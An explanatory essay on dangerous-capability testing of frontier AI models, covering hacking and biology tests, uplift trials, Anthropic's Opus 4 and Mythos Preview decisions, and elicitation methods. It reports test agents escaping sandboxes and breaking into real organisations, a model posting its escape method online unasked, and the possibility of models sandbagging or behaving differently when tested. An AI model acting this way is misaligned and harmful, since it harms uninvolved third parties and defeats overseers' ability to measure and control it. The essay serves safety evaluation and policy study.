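# Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities: why it is done, how it can cause harm, and whether to manage the risk or forbid the tests

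## What a dangerous-capability test is and what the dispute is about

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a person make a biological weapon. Developers, government institutes and a few specialist companies run these tests on the newest models, usually before release. Testers want to find the most a model can do, so they give it help and often remove protections that the public version has. The dispute is over how far testers should be allowed to go, because the conditions that make a test revealing can also let it harm people who are not involved.

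Most of the tests concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes potential danger in its definition of a frontier model, which is a highly capable general model that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition uses "could" because nobody knows at the outset which models have such capabilities. A model picks up its skills in training, from very large amounts of text and computer code. Its developers do not build these skills in one at a time, and they neither wanted nor foresaw some of them.

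Many testers started from the list of nine dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Several would help a human attacker, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, manipulating people, and giving usable instructions for a weapon. Others would matter most if a model were working against the people in charge of it, such as telling a test apart from real use, or copying itself to other computers and earning the money to rent them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, calls a skill "dangerous" only if it weakens a real constraint on the way to some harm. By that standard, explaining uranium enrichment well is not enough, because an attacker would still need to get the uranium.

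### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do when it tries, while a propensity is something it tends to do. Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, show the difference. AISI tests models on simplified versions of the tasks they would have to complete to copy themselves onto other machines. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the success rate on these tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. At that point, AISI had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself unprompted.

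Testers need to measure both a model's capabilities and its tendencies, and to measure them separately. A model with no bad tendencies of its own is still dangerous if it helps a malicious user when asked. Refusing to write an attack program doesn't show whether a model could write one, which matters because users keep finding ways around refusals.

Refusals are one of a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules that keep a released model from causing harm. Another common safeguard is the classifier, a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Testers usually want some safeguards removed or reduced for a capability test. Developers often give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier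 AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses the center. The safeguards removed vary from test to test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns hacking tests in which the company, which makes the Claude models, left out the classifiers and monitoring but kept the models' safety training. In some other tests, it uses "helpful-only" versions, which also lack that training.

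Besides removing obstacles, testers need to practise elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, more time, repeated attempts or further training. This can make a large difference to the results. Shevlane and colleagues noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. Earlier tests without such prompting would have underestimated the model.

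### An ordinary test, from start to finish

A standard test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag challenge, which AI testers borrowed from contests between human security experts. The model attempts it as an agent, meaning that it uses tools and works through many steps on its own.

The testers first connect a few simulated computers in a small network inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep what happens in it from affecting anything outside. They hide a "flag", a piece of secret text too random to guess, on one machine and start the agent on another. They tell the agent in writing that the flag is somewhere on the network and that it should break in and fetch it, but they leave the method to the agent. Anthropic describes one such task in which the model played an employee of a made-up company and attacked that company's internal systems.

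The model then works in a loop. It writes a command, a program runs the command inside the sandbox and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. An agent might begin by listing the machines that respond, then check which services each one runs. If one has a login page with a weak password, the agent might get in, search the files and find credentials for a second machine. If those credentials fail, it goes back and tries something else. A run may take a handful of commands or many hundreds. It ends when the agent submits what it believes to be the flag, or when it runs out of its allotted time or computation.

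A program scores each run by comparing the text the agent submitted with the text the testers hid. The run succeeds if the two match, so no expert has to judge the attack. Because luck can affect a single run, testers repeat each task and calculate a success rate for a given level of difficulty. For its trends report, AISI normally ran each task ten times per model. On apprentice-level computer security tasks, the average success rate in AISI's tests rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025. In 2025, AISI also saw a model complete, for the first time, a task that would normally require more than ten years' experience.

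Testers have had to make these challenges harder quickly. Anthropic's first hacking tests, in February 2025, used Cybench, a public collection of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for developers, reports in *A Frontier Fortnight* that tasks in which testers pointed the model to the vulnerable spot and asked it to find and exploit the bug were standard one year and insufficient the next. Testers now rely more on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that imitate a real organisation's systems and require an agent to link many separate break-ins. By spring 2026, two models had solved one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from beginning to end.

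Biology and chemistry need another approach, because nobody can let a model carry the corresponding task through to the end and then check for a pathogen. Testers look at parts of the problem instead:

- **Knowledge questions.** AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. Specialists, mostly with doctorates, score 38% and 48% on them. Models passed the biology specialists in 2024.
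- **Safe stand-in tasks.** A model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure, and graders mark them from 1 to 10. Anything under 5 lacks a component without which the procedure cannot work. AISI has had some of the instructions tried out in a real laboratory, as a check on the marks.
- **Trials with people.** These measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. In one AISI study, people without scientific training who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

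Someone with a good plan may still fail to complete the experiment. CSIS cites a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work, some of them with models from mid-2025, and the models made no significant difference to how many people completed the sequence of steps. Later models may do better, but a biological test would still leave more to interpretation than a captured flag in a cybersecurity test, because someone has to estimate how well a high score on a written test predicts success in the laboratory.

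### How the tests arose and who runs them

AI researchers had long tested models for bias, truthfulness and offensive language. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, proposed also testing for risks on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, and for the propensity to use them, both during training and before release. Developers could then respond to bad results by delaying a training run, stopping a release or tightening security. They compared this with food, drugs, cars and airliners, where safety rules already depend on assessing new products. They called such testing necessary but not sufficient, and warned that it brought hazards of its own.

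A little of this work had already begun. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center in California, had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread by themselves before their developers released them widely. The team later became METR, an independent non-profit. In the same year, Anderljung and colleagues called for government rules requiring developers to assess risks, partly through capability tests, and to let outside experts examine their models.

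Governments moved quickly, mostly through voluntary agreements. Britain founded AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023, and it was testing models by November. In April 2024 it agreed to test models jointly with a new American counterpart, now CAISI. The American institute announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Before the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

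Developers probably still do most of the testing. They know their models best and have the deepest access to them. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. It has £360 million in government funding, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CAISI had nonetheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models the public had not seen, and had extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. One argument for government testing, which AISI made in October 2024, is that government testers can use national-security information to judge a risk.

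US intelligence services have since become involved in testing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities, in which the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Developers take part voluntarily. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have their own institutes.

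Outside specialists also run tests. METR tests models and reviews developers' safety work. Irregular, a contractor formerly called Pattern Labs, builds simulated networks and runs models against them. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it. A single test may therefore involve one company's model, another company's simulated network and a government interested in the result.

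### Three positions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its hacking tests had escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that its own models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Until then, the argument over how to test had been largely about hypothetical incidents.

Much of the testing is undisputed. A set of chemistry questions, for example, harms nobody as long as the questions stay private. The dispute is about the more hazardous tests: those of capable agents with real tools and few safeguards, those of models deliberately trained to be dangerous, and laboratory work that comes close to a real weapon. Three broad positions on these are possible.

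One view is that the most hazardous tests should be forbidden because their worst outcome is so bad, or so hard to contain, that no precaution justifies running them, especially when the people who would suffer never agreed to the risk. Developers would then have to judge the ability by safer, less direct means or assume that the model has it. CSIS partly supports this view, though it does not call for a ban. It holds that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce military systems, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that they should not do so after the recent failures of containment.

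One option is to **run the hazardous tests under conditions that limit outside harm**. Testers still remove safeguards where necessary, but they restrict what the agent can reach, specify which targets are allowed and monitor the run live. Supporters accept that this makes the tests somewhat less realistic. AISI has moved towards this position. In July 2026 it discovered that agents in one of its own tests had been acting against real people and organisations online, and it now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

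One view is that the tests should be as free of restriction as possible, because criminals and hostile states will work under no such limits. A model that fails at a dangerous task in a closed-off test might have succeeded with the open internet and a free choice of methods, and its developer would then release it with too little protection. AISI reasoned similarly when it designed the test that went wrong. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to match what a capable human attacker could do, and it described these choices as common practice in the field.

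## What the results are used for

How much risk a test can justify depends partly on what its result is good for. Developers use results to choose a model's safeguards, to decide how closely to guard it against theft, and to settle who may use it. Supporters of testing argue that nobody can make these choices well without looking for dangerous capabilities. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model can have a dangerous capability before anyone has looked for it.
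2. If the developer doesn't find the capability, then users, attackers or the model itself may find it later.
3. The right safeguards, security and release terms depend on whether the model has it.
4. Someone should therefore look before anyone can misuse it.

### Where the argument could fail

Developers can't yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the way they train it. If they could, nobody would need to test for them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called predicting a model's abilities before training it "a fun guessing game". Extending the trend from earlier models works somewhat better but can still be far off. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then substantially exceeded even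 that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Developers can use such forecasts to start preparing safeguards, but not to tell which model will need them.

An undiscovered capability matters partly because outsiders may find it. Later testers sometimes get far more out of a model than the first ones did. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a better set-up, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts, according to Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). A developer can make it harder for attackers to find missed capabilities by keeping the model private or monitoring its use, provided that nobody steals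 it.

Whether a model would find and use a capability on its own depends on its propensities, which testers understand much less well than its capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives some reason for concern. Testers told an early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message to a researcher. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

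Knowing about a capability would also be useless if the developer would act the same way whatever the result. It might give every new model the strictest protection without testing it, although Anthropic acknowledges that its stronger filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Or it might ignore the tests, but the two release decisions described below are evidence that at least one developer did not ignore them.

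Even if someone should look for dangerous capabilities before attackers do, some ways of looking may be unacceptable. Testers have to find the capability first without causing the harm they are trying to prevent. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not nation states. The argument for looking first also doesn't establish how realistic the tests have to be. Anthropic based its decision about Claude Opus 4 largely on written work, whereas Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws in real software.

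### Claude Opus 4: stricter protection without proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities at which a model needs stronger protection. The threshold that mattered in May 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy also required stronger protection if Anthropic had not yet established that a model was far enough below the threshold.

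The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a list of the necessary steps. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model due for release alongside Opus 4, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet group's result. All participants still made critical errors.

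Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable, and one of five times or more a significant added risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Results on other tests were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as evidence that the model was under the threshold, and a score above 80% as evidence that it was over. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, fewer than the 27 that Anthropic had set as its level of concern.

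Anthropic released Opus 4 under the stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and described this as precautionary and provisional. It added classifiers aimed at these weapons and offered rewards to people who found ways past them. It also had more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, giving staff a better chance of noticing.

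Anthropic had expected some model to need these protections soon, and it says that in the lead-up to the release it decided to use them, so the tests did not prompt all of this work. But the results did affect which model got the protections. Sonnet 4 scored lower in the uplift trial and on the virology tasks, and Anthropic released it under the lighter standard.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, criticised the evidence on several points. Models had already matched or passed experts on most of the public question sets, and it is hard to say what a high score means for building a weapon. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme for its uplift trial or explained how it chose the thresholds. The upper threshold looked odd, because the internet group scored 25% and a group with a model would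 have needed five times that, or 125%. The tests also barely covered hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment, which sceptics consider major obstacles.

They still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified. The company's policy required evidence that Opus 4 couldn't help an amateur build a weapon, and that evidence was weak, as was the evidence that it could. The conclusion seems right, although it means the tests did more to show that Anthropic had no good reason to dismiss the danger than to show that the danger was real.

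Most developers had less evidence to base their decisions on. Ho and Berg counted ten biological tests for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found none published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven companies to have run such a trial, though Ho and Berg also mention an earlier one on Meta's Llama 3.

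### Claude Mythos Preview: a limited release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The main reason was the model's skill at computer security, especially at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to take control of a system or damage it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, were most concerned that the model could carry an attack from a flaw to a complete chain of exploits.

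This ability had appeared quickly. In March, Anthropic had written that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The conditions were easier than in a real attack, because the testers supplied the crashes to start from and left out some of the browser's defences. Even so, a developer relying on the previous month's assessment would have badly underestimated the new model.

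The researchers also ran the model on real software in containers cut off from the internet. It found serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. When a dangerous capability arises this way, a developer has no particular reason to expect it without testing for it.

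British government testers reached a similar view of the model's abilities. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

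Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The terms restricted them to security work. Classifiers monitored their use of the model but didn't block it, because blocking would have hindered defensive work too. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage at first if developers are careless about release.

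Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of a test result, but according to a footnote in the system card, the company's scaling policy did not require it to. Another company with the same result could have released the model to everyone.

The restriction was also temporary. By late July, Anthropic's most capable generally available model was Claude Fable 5, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed its Fable models to release abilities on the level of Mythos Preview more broadly. The tests had given defenders a head start of some months.

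### Testing before and after safeguards

Tests on a model without safeguards estimate what someone could do with unrestricted access. People get such access, or something close to it, by using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, or by retraining a model until it stops refusing. They could also steal the weights. Tests with the safeguards in place check whether the protections stop people who use the model in the ordinary way or try to trick it.

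Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers need both answers before they can decide on a release. They work through the four possible combinations:

| | The model reliably refuses | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers find no dangerous capability** | Release is probably safe, even if anyone can download the weights | Release may be safe, but more capable models will need better safeguards |
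| **Testers find a dangerous capability** | Restricted access may be safe if the developer protects the weights | The developer should improve the safeguards before any release |

To illustrate this, they tested four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then measured how often the models complied with 39 open-ended requests that were more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 showed similar ability, scoring 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A tester who looked only at ability would have missed this difference, and one who looked only at refusals would have rated o1 about the same as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored just 45% on the chemistry questions and would presumably be less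 useful to someone who got past its safeguards.

Anthropic removed Opus 4's safeguards for the uplift trial. It later repeated a set of simple biology-related requests with the ASL-3 safeguards in place, and reports that the safeguards blocked all of the harmful responses. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop simple requests, but weaker evidence that they would stop a skilled attacker, who would keep trying different approaches. The uplift trial gives a better idea of how much such an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards.

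Bowen and colleagues answer the objection that a developer needs only one reassuring result, either that a model can't do anything dangerous or that it always refuses. They argue that refusals will matter for the next, more capable model even if the current one lacks dangerous abilities, and that hidden abilities matter even if the model always refuses, because attackers may get past safeguards that looked reliable. Both points are persuasive for frontier models, since developers replace them quickly and jailbreaks keep appearing.

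They take more seriously the objection that making a version without safeguards creates something worth stealing. Their answer is to restrict access to it and guard it well, which reduces the danger without removing it. Testers may not always need such a version. On one of the virology tasks, the ordinary version of Opus 4 scored higher than the helpful-only versions.

### How much a result can prove

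A model that breaks into a network during a test is clearly able to, but if it fails, the testers may just not have found the right approach. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can therefore set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. This limit may be acceptable when testing for misuse, because testers only have to find whatever attackers could find. It is a bigger problem for a model that might act against its developer, since the model could use abilities that no human had brought out. It might also do badly on purpose to hide them.

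Failing a test does not necessarily show that a model lacks a capability. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower, on industrial control systems. The institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

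This is a strong argument against using a failed test as proof of safety, but not against testing. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably run the tests even when they can't justify the assumptions behind the tests. They want developers to publish and defend those assumptions, and regulators to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Bowen and colleagues propose treating every result as a minimum and leaving a margin for what testers have missed. The margin is hard to choose, since for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows it would have had to cover the gap between 5% and 100%.

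Another complaint is that success in a test often proves too little. Ho and Berg are reassured when a model does badly on biology questions, but find a good result very hard to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart are not reassured by failure. The two views can both be right, because a failure is reassuring only when the testers have tried hard and the task is one that an attacker couldn't avoid.

Anyone who finds success on written tests unconvincing should want harder and more realistic tests. Ho and Berg think that trials in physical laboratories are probably necessary to answer the sceptics. It would also help if developers and governments agreed beforehand on what result would justify burdensome action. Otherwise they can respond to every success by asking for a harder test, while the model becomes more capable. But more realistic tests carry their own risk, because the most conclusive ones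 are those closest to real attacks and real weapons.

Testers also lack time and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some outside testers had days to study a model where they once had weeks. Several groups often shared a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use. Building a hard test can also be expensive. The head of one testing company said that information about a single unknown software flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Even AISI, which is well funded, stopped each simulated attack by Mythos Preview after 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), while the model's performance was still improving.

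More money and earlier access would fix many of these problems, so they are mainly an argument for better testing. Until testers get both, the problems are also a reason to distrust reassuring results. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that outside testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. Developers also have an incentive to avoid finding worrying results, which can mean extra work and restrictions on their own product.

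Some testers think that testing just before release is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or in the developer's own tests. In February 2026, before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. The check did not catch everything. The version that posted its escape method online was one that Anthropic had already put into internal use.

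## What it takes to find a model's real limit

An attacker whose first request fails can reword it, add better tools, pay for more computing power or start again, and may keep trying for months. A tester who stops after a few tries has measured less capability than the attacker will eventually have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up unless it describes the elicitation. The audit cites work by METR in which better elicitation made a much larger difference than moving to the next version of a model.

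OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes a serious attempt to approximate what an imagined attacker could get out of the model. The company uses the highest settings, the best supporting software available and a version that almost never refuses, and it suggests further training if the weights will be released. Even then, it treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

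### Switching off filters and refusals

If testers count answers blocked by a classifier as failures, they will underestimate what someone who gets past the classifier could do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a released product's protections can hide the model's real limit. Switching off the classifiers fixes this, but it also removes a barrier that might have stopped an agent halfway through a harmful action.

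Many models will still refuse because they were trained to. Testers then need a helpful-only version, which the developer may have to make specially. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers often train a model for several aims at once, so there may never have been a finished version without refusals. Attempts to remove refusals can also fail. Meta described some of its hacking tests on Llama 3 as running "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing some requests. A low score in such a test could mean either that the model was unable to do the task or that it refused.

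Removing a model's refusals does not seem to reduce its ability much. Bowen and colleagues retrained models from the Llama 3 family to stop refusing, and the models' scores on multiple-choice chemistry questions did not drop much. In biology, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that models that don't refuse can match the median human expert at writing scripts and protocols for one-off tasks.

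A helpful-only model is risky because it will help anyone who can access it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a dishonest outside tester who uses one to carry out a real cyberattack. When run as an agent, such a model is also less likely to stop on its own if a task turns harmful.

### Tools and internet access

A model without tools can describe a break-in but can't attempt one. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which government institutes from several countries took individual tools away from two agents working on capture-the-flag challenges. Success rates fell a little. The agents mostly found workarounds, such as using the programming language Python to run commands they could no longer enter directly, because the underlying software was still installed.

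On one set of challenges, working around the loss of the Python tool raised token use about 13-fold for one agent and 120-fold for the other. A tester with a tight token limit could easily mistake the effect of a missing tool for a lack of ability.

Internet access lets an agent read documentation, download attack software and look up known flaws. Real attackers can do all of this, so a test without internet access may understate what they could do with the model. But access also connects the agent to other people's computers, so it is probably the most hazardous test setting for third parties. In another part of the joint exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, the institutes gave agents tools that only simulated their effects, accepting some loss of realism to avoid affecting the real world by accident.

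### Long working time

Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task. AISI raised the cap in *More compute, more capability* to see what it had been missing. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in its set of short hacking challenges only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack on a company network, and no model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

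AISI also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The estimate that hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months used the lower cap. With the higher cap, the trend is about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

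The reason seems to be that longer tasks need more tokens. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones testers most want to know about. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that each tenfold increase in computation added roughly the same amount of progress, with no levelling off within the range tested.

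A larger token budget does not always help. In the joint exercise, the two models gained almost nothing beyond a million tokens. One of them hit the limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder challenges, but doubling the limit barely improved its results. The other usually stopped early. The two findings are compatible, since AISI found that newer models make better use of extra computation, and that the benefit is greatest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

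Testers should keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. If they stop earlier, the result partly reflects how much they were willing to spend. Longer runs add some hazard, though, because the agent takes more actions and its supervisors have more to read.

### Many attempts, and what zero successes prove

An attacker often needs to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance of failing *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 2% chance per attempt, this gives:

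| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

A tester who tries once will almost certainly miss a success that an attacker could almost certainly get by writing a short program to try 200 times. Inconsistent results are common in practice. On the easier of the two sets of challenges in the joint exercise, one model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. The other model had mixed results on 39, so for each model, a single attempt at about half the tasks could have either succeeded or failed.

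The formula can also exaggerate the danger. If a model lacks essential knowledge, 200 attempts may all fail for the same reason. An average success rate of 2% might come from a model that always solves one task in fifty and never solves the others, in which case repeated attempts don't help. The attacker also has to recognise a success. This is easy with a break-in, although failed attempts may alert the defenders. Someone with 200 different laboratory plans would have to find out which worked.

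A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to do the task occasionally. If it fails all *n* independent attempts, the upper bound on its success rate, at the usual 95% confidence level, is roughly 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero successes in 50 attempts is therefore compatible with a 6% success rate, which would give an attacker who also made 50 attempts about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 150 failures in a row to lower the bound to 2%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

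This calculation accounts only for bad luck. Testers can't use it to predict what would happen with better tools or a larger budget, however many failures they collect.

Testers who want an average need fewer repetitions. In the joint exercise, the uncertainty in the success rate shrank little after five attempts per task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes this average from the best an agent can achieve when it has enough resources to get past incidental failures. Finding that best result often requires a person to fix such failures by hand, which is feasible for a few tasks but not for hundreds.

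Repeating a test made up of written questions has little downside beyond the computing power it uses. With agents, repetition also makes an accident more likely. If one run in a thousand affected something outside the sandbox, a thousand independent runs would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

### Further training

Testers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it on examples of the task they are worried about. This can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not. Fine-tuning matters most for models that outsiders can train too, because the developer either publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. Without it, testers would assess a weaker model than the one an attacker could make. Bowen and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, so users could easily remove its safeguards.

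Unlike the other methods, fine-tuning may make the model more dangerous as well as reveal what it could already do. If a model passes a test after training on thousands of expert examples, its success is partly due to those examples, so testers have to ask whether a realistic attacker could gather similar data. They also end up with a more dangerous model and a recipe for making another, and someone could steal or leak either one.

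### Harder and more realistic tasks

A test can't reveal a model's limit if the model gets nearly everything right. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking challenges, which would take a person up to 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer tasks. The biology question sets on which models already outscore experts have the same problem.

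Realistic tests can also correct overestimates of a model's ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that standard tests often resemble the tasks developers train their models on, and so may overstate practical ability. For example, a model that always guesses can score better on multiple-choice medical questions but be worse for a doctor who relies on it. Another reason for realism is that a model may perform differently when it recognises a test.

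Tests become more dangerous as they become more realistic, because harder hacking tasks need targets that behave like real networks, and more realistic biology tasks bring people closer to the skills and materials needed to make a weapon.

### Uplift trials

Uplift trials such as Anthropic's on Opus 4 compare people who have only the internet with people who also have the model. In a well-designed trial, researchers assign people to the groups at random and give both groups the same task, and the graders don't know which group produced each result. Without the internet-only group, researchers would credit the model with help that people could have found for themselves.

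In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend also having the model do the task alone, to see whether the people contributed anything or just passed on its answers. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio of the two groups' scores is infinite, which they treat as the most serious kind of warning.

#### A trial in a real laboratory

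The 153-person trial that CSIS cited is the largest of its kind in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran between June and August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers off.

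Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work, without instruction, on five tasks that together represented the laboratory work of producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three of the tasks that formed the core sequence.

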